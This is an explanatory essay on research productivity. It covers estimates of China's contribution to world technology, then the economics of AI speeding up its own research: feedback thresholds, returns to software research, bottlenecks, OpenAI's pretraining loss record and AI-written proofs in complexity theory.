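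In *From Imitation to Innovation*, König, Song and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate both how much research contributed to productivity and how much of it was misdirected. In their model, each firm has a place on a productivity ladder and can either imitate or pay for research to try to discover something itself. A firm that imitates meets another firm at random and may climb a rung if that firm is more productive. Imitation works well near the bottom of the ladder, where most other firms are ahead, and badly near the top.

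König and colleagues fitted the model to Chinese manufacturers between 2007 and 2012. The basic version implies productivity growth of 3.6 percent a year, compared with 3 percent in the data. Over a short period, imitation accounts for 80 percent of that growth and innovation for 20 percent. But without innovation, firms would eventually run out of better firms to imitate and growth would stop.

The 20 percent could include a good deal of catching up, so it is not an estimate of China's contribution to the world frontier. Firms in the model imitate other Chinese firms, and "innovation" includes any advance a firm makes through its own research. A manufacturer that spends money adapting a German process would therefore count as an innovator.

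Much of the research spending went to the wrong firms. Ideally, the most productive firms would do the research, since they have the least to gain from imitation. But König, Song and colleagues (2022) explain in *Innovation versus imitation* that Chinese policy steers resources towards state-owned companies and private ones with political connections. Large, mediocre firms then do research that smaller and better ones cannot afford. In the paper's model, halving the variance of these distortions would raise long-run productivity growth from 3.6 to 4.7 percent a year.

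Simply subsidising more research has a smaller effect. If subsidies raised the share of firms doing research from 12 to 20 percent, growth would rise to 4.4 percent. If they led every firm to do research, growth would be only 3.8 percent, because weak firms would waste effort trying to make discoveries when they could be learning from better firms.

König and colleagues also tried a version in which firms can fake research to collect subsidies. In that version, about 10 percent of all firms can cheat, and because few firms report any research, two-thirds of those that do are fakes, though their share of the money may not be two-thirds. The genuine researchers are more than twice as likely to succeed as in the version without cheating. Both versions fit the data about equally well, so fraud on this scale is possible but not established.

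Taiwan is a useful comparison because its economy also relies on manufacturing exports. A research project there had about a 9 percent chance of moving a firm up a rung, compared with 5 percent in China. With Taiwan's costs and success rates for both research and imitation, China's productivity would have grown by 6 percent a year, even with all its distortions. These estimates cover a period ending in 2012, when China spent far less on research than it does now, and its companies may have become better at research since.

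### Chinese ideas in use abroad

Tracing how Chinese research is used abroad is harder than counting papers, and the results differ greatly between fields. In medicine, a treatment that works on patients in Shanghai should also work on patients in Boston. The economist Alex Tabarrok writes in *The Simple Mathematics of Chinese Innovation*, on Marginal Revolution, that Chinese pharmaceutical innovation "is now saving American lives", but gives no figures.

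Medicine seems to be one of China's weaker fields, judging by published papers. In 2024 The Economist reported that America produced roughly four times as many highly influential papers in clinical medicine as China did. Research Information's *China extends lead in Nature Index global research rankings* reports that America also led the health sciences in the 2026 index. According to the biologists' federation FASEB, America still has a larger share of its health and biology papers in the world's top 1 percent than China does.

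Tim Dafforn, a professor of biotechnology in Birmingham, told The Economist that these sciences need deep specialist knowledge, which China found harder to import and build on quickly. In many areas of medicine, though, China publishes more papers that cite the influential work than any other country does. Its scientists are following the field closely, as researchers often do before contributing to it.

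Scientific collaboration with China has already produced some results that are useful elsewhere. In 2015 researchers at Cardiff University and South China Agricultural University identified a gene that makes bacteria resistant to the antibiotic colistin. China, the drug's biggest consumer, banned it from animal feed, and resistance fell in animals and people. Resistant bacteria spread across borders, so other countries probably benefited too. During the covid-19 pandemic, Oxford's engineering department and its research centre in Suzhou developed a rapid test that British airports used. These two examples don't show how often research in China helps solve problems in other countries.

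Catching up can be difficult to separate from new technology, as solar power shows. According to Xie and Freeman, China made less than 1 percent of the world's solar cells in 2000–2001, over 40 percent in 2010 and 60 percent in 2017. American and European buyers benefited whether or not Chinese scientists had invented anything. Strong sales showed no advance in technology if they were due to cheap energy, but Chinese engineers did move the frontier if they found ways to make the same cell with less silicon and fewer faults.

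Research on next-generation solar cells is clearer evidence. *The Economist* found that Chinese scientists dominated publications on perovskite cells, which could be much more efficient than silicon ones. Tabarrok cites a *New York Times* analysis that puts China ahead in solar power, batteries and hydrogen by high-quality patents and scientific citations. These measures reflect new knowledge more directly than production figures do, though citations are again subject to home bias.

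China produced about 40 percent of the world's AI research papers in 2024, compared with roughly 10 percent for America. One of the most cited papers in any science, which showed how to train deep neural networks to recognise images, came from researchers working in China for the American company Microsoft. One study found that AI researchers in China and America received 75 percent more citations on average when they had a co-author from the other country. Good researchers may be more likely to find foreign partners, so collaboration probably accounts for only part of that gain.

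### Tabarrok's argument and its limits

Tabarrok begins his case for welcoming Chinese science by noting that China has about one and a half times as many full-time researchers as America. He adds that if one worker in a thousand has exceptional intellectual ability, China has about 770,000 such people and America 170,000. The second comparison assumes that such ability is equally common in both countries, and China benefits from it only if its schools find these people.

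Tabarrok next draws on a point Paul Romer stressed, that ideas are nonrival. When more scientists work on a disease, a cure becomes more likely, and patients everywhere can benefit. Tabarrok thinks a Chinese cure for cancer would be "99% as wonderful" for the world as an American one. He thinks the real danger is Americans believing that every Chinese patent is a loss.

The argument is strong for medicines, crops and basic science. It is weaker for weapons, since a better missile in one country makes its rivals less safe, and many Chinese universities have defence laboratories. Everyone could use a nonrival idea, but they must first hear about it and have permission to use it, and several barriers now make this harder.

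Some of the barriers to sharing research come from China itself. Its government wants the country to be self-reliant in many technologies and wants to give less weight to international publications when it judges researchers. Its rules have made it harder for foreign collaborators to take data out of the country. A Chinese plant scientist told The Economist that she had to ask permission a year in advance to attend conferences abroad. Commercial secrecy also limits sharing, as it does everywhere, because companies don't want competitors to learn about the cheaper processes they have found.

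Western governments have also created barriers to research collaboration with China. In 2018 the United States launched the China Initiative, a search for spies in universities and industry. Qiu and colleagues say it appears to have harmed American and Chinese scientists about equally. The European Union has effectively excluded Chinese universities from its Horizon research funding, except for climate and environmental projects.

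International collaboration has declined, though unevenly. NISTEP found in 2024 that the share of papers with authors from more than one country had been falling in every field since about 2020, particularly in China. But *An Age of Disentangled Research?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that China's joint work had not declined with every partner as it had with the United States. Its work with the European Union was holding steady, and its work with Japan, South Korea and the leading research countries of Africa and Latin America was growing. Research may be dividing into blocs as a result. JST's *Science and Technology Indicators 2024* describes two groups of highly cited papers, one cited mainly by rich countries and the other mainly by China and developing countries.

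Export controls can waste research in a different way, by leading engineers to duplicate existing technology. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China since 2022. If Chinese engineers spend ten years recreating a machine that a Dutch company already sells, all their labour adds to world research effort, but it doesn't move the frontier until they make something better or cheaper. The work is difficult, and China may need the machine. This is the kind of duplication that makes λ less than 1, but here governments are creating it deliberately.

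### Catching up and breaking new ground

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) distinguishes borrowed ideas from new ones by tracing where the phrases in Chinese patents first appeared. It counts a phrase as old if it first appeared more than ten years before the patent application. In 2025, 41 percent of the old phrases came from the United States and 3 percent from China, and these shares had been fairly stable. But China was the leading source of the new phrases.

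Chinese inventors still build mostly on foreign work, but they now get more of their recent ideas from China than from any other country. This is good evidence that Chinese science has become original enough to supply Chinese industry with ideas. It is weaker evidence of influence abroad, since Chinese inventors may favour Chinese ideas just as Chinese scientists favour Chinese papers. Counting how often phrases that originated in China appear in American and German patents would be a better test. The findings also imply that cutting China off from foreign science would slow its innovation less than it once would have.

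*China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026), which uses tens of millions of articles since 1990, finds that China leads in entering areas that others will soon crowd into. It lags in opening new fields by combining ideas in surprising ways that later become routine. China took the lead in emerging areas about a decade ago, before it led in the number of papers.

Opening new fields and developing existing ones both advance the frontier. Most of a field's useful results come after it has opened, and China can put large teams on a promising problem quickly. Some Chinese university laboratories have 20 to 40 people working on a single quantum computing experiment. But if everyone moves into the same areas, more work is duplicated and fewer people look for the next ones.

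The evidence on disruptive papers, which change what later researchers build on, is mixed. *China leads scientific trends* finds that by 2018 China had the largest share of the world's most disruptive 5 percent of papers, but only because it published so many. The proportion of Chinese papers in that group was falling. *China's Shrinking Home Bias* uses different measures and finds that Chinese papers are becoming more disruptive and approaching Western levels. The total number of disruptive papers matters more for the frontier than the proportion, and both studies are consistent with a growing total.

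Growth in output and sales therefore mainly measures catching up, as does most of the productivity growth in König and colleagues' model. Citations from abroad, new phrases in patents and early entry into new fields are better evidence of movement at the frontier. By these measures China has clearly begun to contribute, but a given amount of research there probably still adds less to world knowledge than the same amount in America or Europe.

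The size of that discount makes a large difference to the estimate that China's expansion since 2000 would eventually raise world technology by about 10 percent. That figure valued Chinese research as highly as anyone else's. With λ = 1 and a β of 3.1, lower values give:

| Value of Chinese research relative to the same spending elsewhere | Extra world research effort from China's rise since 2000 | Eventual gain in world technology |
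|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 10% |
| 75% | 27% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% | 5.5% |
| 25% | 9% | 3% |

Nobody has measured the value directly. About 58 percent of Chinese citations remain after Qiu and colleagues' correction, which would imply a gain of about 6 percent, but citations are only a rough guide to technology. The value can also change while the number of scientists stays the same. If freer travel, publication and trade raised it from 50 to 75 percent, world technology would eventually be about 2 percent more advanced.

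## Computing and AI as research inputs

The number of human researchers depends on births, schools and the share of workers who go into research, but computing power and AI systems do not have those limits. A laboratory can buy chips as fast as factories make them, and a company that has trained an AI system can run as many copies as its chips allow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's computing capacity for AI grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At 4 percent growth a year, the number of human researchers would take about 17 years to double.

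### An input that can be copied

Each new scientist takes more than 20 years to educate, but a company can train an AI system once and then copy it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading system can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second.

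A copy of an AI system may do much less work than a scientist. If a system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do only as much as a few thousand experts. But the cost of running a system of given ability falls quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of achieving a given score on benchmark tests falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, a score of 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall and much faster than the average.

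The price of a given amount of AI work replaces the wage when calculating the effective number of researchers. As that price falls, a fixed budget buys 13 times as much work after one year and 169 times as much after two. This applies only to work that AI systems can already do.

The effect on total research effort depends on how much of the budget goes to each input. Suppose a field spends 90 percent of its budget on people, whose number grows by 4 percent a year, and 10 percent on computing, which triples every year. Tripling every year is a continuous growth rate of 110 percent, so research effort, weighted by spending, grows by 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 110 = 14.6 percent a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology growth would settle at 4.9 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent if all inputs grew by 4 percent. If the number of people stopped growing, technology would still grow by 3.7 percent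 a year.

The example assumes that computing keeps its 10 percent share of spending while its quantity triples every year. For that to happen, researchers must keep finding ways to replace people with computing. If some tasks still need a person, each additional chip is less useful than the last, and growth falls back towards the rate that the number of people can support.

The money available for computing is also limited. If spending started at 1 percent of the world's economic output and tripled every year, it would exceed all of that output in a little over four years. Research effort could then keep growing quickly only if chips or AI systems kept improving, which depends largely on whether AI can speed up the research that improves it.

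### When AI progress feeds AI research

Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and eight co-authors study this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing.

They begin with the idea production function, taking algorithmic efficiency as the technology. This efficiency rises when developers find ways to reach the same performance with less computing. For example, the computing needed to match the language model GPT-2 on one measure fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

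If efficiency rises by 1 percent, the amount a fixed team adds to it each year changes by 1 − β percent. Economists call the ratio of these two percentage changes an elasticity. With a fixed team, growth speeds up only if the elasticity exceeds 1, which means β must be negative. Research would have to become easier as technology advanced, which is rare in the historical data.

Cunningham and his co-authors then let AI do some of the research. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of two elasticities:

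feedback through AI = (% rise in capability when efficiency rises by 1%) × (% rise in the speed of algorithmic progress when capability rises by 1%)

Acceleration sustains itself if the combined elasticity exceeds 1:

(1 − β) + feedback through AI > 1

Subtracting 1 from both sides and moving β to the right leaves:

feedback through AI > β

For growth to accelerate, each improvement must speed up research by more than harder problems slow it down. Suppose β is 0.5, and a 1 percent rise in efficiency makes AI systems 2 percent more capable. If each 1 percent of capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.2 percent, the feedback through AI is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The combined elasticity is then 0.9, and growth slows down. If each 1 percent of capability speeds up progress by 0.3 percent instead, the combined elasticity is 1.1 and growth accelerates. Growth is steady when the combined elasticity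 is exactly 1.

Under this condition, AI could do all the research and progress would still keep slowing if β were large enough. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Progress could also begin to accelerate while people were still doing part of the research.

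In other feedback loops, more capable AI systems earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still finance most of their spending. Cunningham and his co-authors expect these loops to be slower and leave them out of their main calculation.

### The 15 percent threshold

To compare the condition with data, they rewrite it as a product of three factors:

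(λ / β) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. Each doubling of efficiency therefore makes the next one about twice as hard.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling the computing used to train a model raises its score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. Each doubling of efficiency also makes the next one twice as hard, so acceleration can sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain more than doubles research effort, which works out at about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic,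 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

The estimate so far is that engineers' productivity rises about 9 percent per point. In February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's models have since gained 16 points, and its engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them almost 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

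The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that coding systems alone probably more than double a researcher's output. He bases this on an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff complete each day. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, which also needs computing.

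But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. If research effort triples every year, the estimates that Cunningham and his co-authors cite imply these thresholds:

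| Yearly rise in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Required gain in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent would be enough. But companies now use so much more AI in their research that research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise all four thresholds.

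A separate calculation suggests the threshold is still some way off. By an older estimate, one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI system. The effect on total research effort is smaller, because AI work is only part of research spending. For one point to raise total effort by 15 percent, AI work would have to account for at least half of the research budget, and perhaps all of it. There are no public data on the current share.

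### Returns to software research

Forethought studied a purer case, in which AI does all the research on AI software and the amount of hardware stays fixed. Its central measure, again λ/β, is how many times software performance doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. If doubling software performance lets AI systems do twice as much research, progress accelerates when this number is above 1.

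Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers who write papers. One AI researcher writes two papers in two months, which doubles efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the six papers for the second doubling, and four researchers need 4.5 months to write the 18 for the third. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. In the model, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, though real software would reach physical limits first.

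Forethought took most of its estimates from Epoch AI's work on several kinds of software:

| Software | Doublings of performance per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, used for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

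These figures leave out some sources of progress, such as new abilities and better training after the first stage. Allowing for them, Forethought guessed that the number for AI software was between 1 and 4. It then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because past progress had depended partly on growing amounts of hardware. For comparison, Bloom and colleagues' figures give about 0.3 for the American economy and 5 for computer chips.

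Forethought's range includes the threshold of 1, so it is unclear from the estimate whether progress would accelerate, but progress could be fast either way. Suppose software takes one month to double when AI takes over the research. If the true value is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If it is 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

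The data behind these estimates have serious flaws. Epoch AI measured research on image recognition by counting researchers, which leaves out the computing they used. If the number of researchers doubles and software performance also doubles, the return appears to be 1. But if the computing available for experiments also grows eightfold and matters as much as the researchers do, research effort rises fourfold (the square root of 2 × 8). That is two doublings of effort for one doubling of performance, so the true return is 0.5.

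The estimate for image recognition, 1.4, is also imprecise, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 even if the data are right. The figure for algorithms in general compares their yearly improvement, 28 percent, with growth of about 7 percent in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Jobs and degrees are loose measures of research on algorithms, and Forethought itself advises readers to treat the result with a lot of scepticism. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for a different kind of evidence in their 2025 essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A company could, for instance, give randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing and compare their progress.

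### Bottlenecks

The most obvious constraint on AI research is the computing needed for experiments. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and the rest for the final training of its models. If AI systems thought of experiments a hundred times as fast but had no more chips to run them on, most of the experiments would have to wait.

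Forethought expects researchers to find ways around limits on computing. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, and AI systems could choose experiments more carefully or stop unpromising ones early. Researchers can also use small experiments in place of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. But some algorithms may work well only in large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, researchers whose computing stopped growing would find fewer improvements, and small experiments would miss some of the best ones.

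Training a leading model can take months, so AI research also needs time. Developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. Using part of the gains to save time slows acceleration but does not necessarily prevent it.

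Data could be harder to replace. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models that combined publicly known designs and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of leading models, AI systems that only improve designs would be working on the smaller source of progress. But AI can also help filter text and create practice problems, so data may become easier to produce as AI improves.

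Tasks that still need people limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly but people took as long as before over the remaining 10 percent, research would be only ten times as fast. People still seem to be needed for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

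When AI helps with only part of a process, progress may speed up and then stall. Suppose a training method has two stages that each use 50 units of computing. If AI makes the first stage ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement in that stage lowers the total only to 50.5. However much AI improves the first stage, the whole process cannot become more than twice as efficient until someone improves the second.

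Even the supply of chips depends partly on politics. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects. AI systems can be copied quickly, but a new data centre needs land, electricity and permission to build.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that one part of AI research had sped up sharply. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then train it to follow instructions and solve problems. They measure how well it predicts text by its loss, or log-perplexity. In an example from Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, a model given "I really like" assigns a probability to the next word, "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of such probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions.

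*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37 and 47 percent for the correct next piece of text.

The METR analysts Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's code. From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

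If loss is the measure of progress, research effort must have grown faster than the problems got harder in 2026. The record does not show which inputs grew, or by how much. Raschka wished OpenAI had plotted loss against the computing used in training. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can tell whether researchers found better methods or used far more chips.

A one-off catch-up could also explain much of the jump. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then released a model that, according to its president Greg Brockman, brought together two years of research. OpenAI could also use computing power that it had previously been unable to use well. That would be a level effect, and the pace should drop once the company has used up the backlog.

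The size of the jump depends heavily on how one treats those two years. Between February and November 2026, loss fell by about 0.12 at the new rate. Over that period and the two years before it combined, loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could come from the way OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this himself.

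OpenAI's models improved greatly during the long flat stretch, which shows how much loss leaves out. The improvement came through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Loss does not depend on this stage of training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Ivanov analysed models that anyone can download and found that, when loss stayed the same, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the leading models' scores (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*).

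Techkoll reports that two broader measures, the ECI and METR's own index of capability, show no break in 2026, when loss began to fall faster. Loss at Anthropic also seems to have fallen faster that year, but the change is less clear. A sevenfold acceleration in the decline of loss is therefore not evidence that AI's usefulness for research, which drives the feedback loop, grew seven times as fast.

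Anthropic's models have improved faster on broader tests as well. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of the speed-up but has no decisive evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of notes still being added to, suggests that Anthropic may instead have had the same speed-up as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and AI systems were then too weak to help much with research. Epoch AI found that this earlier acceleration coincided with more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer, and that one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

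The pretraining record is strong evidence that pretraining had not run into problems too hard for OpenAI to solve, but weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. If the jump came from a backlog, progress should slow as OpenAI uses it up, whereas feedback from AI should keep loss falling quickly even if computing grows more slowly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He also proposed, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), that AI companies use loss as a shared measure for safety standards, which would give outsiders more data for comparing these explanations.

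### A mathematical problem from the 1970s

AI has already solved problems that human researchers had failed to solve for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The question had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

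Larger grids have many more terms, but mathematicians know a shortcut that computes the determinant of a grid with n rows in about n³ additions and multiplications. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so no fixed power of n is enough. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

Specialists had worked on the problem for more than 45 years, so AI clearly achieved something that human researchers had not. It is much less clear how hard the problem was for AI. Calculating that would require knowing how much computing the companies used, including on failed attempts. A single success is also weak evidence about the average problem. The related and even more famous question of whether P equals NP was still open in early December. Because two companies proved the same theorem, research input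 grew by more than knowledge did, and this kind of duplication lowers λ.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. With such a checker, AI systems can try many arguments and discard the wrong ones without waiting for a person. Proofs also need no materials, patients or laboratory, so a company that doubles its computing can double almost every input to the research.

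Physical experiments limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a new drug takes two years of analysis and eight years of trials. If AI makes the analysis a hundred times as fast, the project still takes just over eight years, a saving of about 20 percent. AI could save more time by choosing better drugs, so that fewer trials fail, and companies could run more trials at once. But every trial needs patients and doctors, and it takes time to see whether a treatment works.

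Many fields lie between these two cases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI could bring breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress remains slow in messier fields. A chemist with better simulations might find a promising material in a day, but someone still has to make it and test how long it lasts. If researchers cannot speed up such tests, the growth of laboratories and testing equipment will limit progress even when the supply of AI researchers is almost unlimited.
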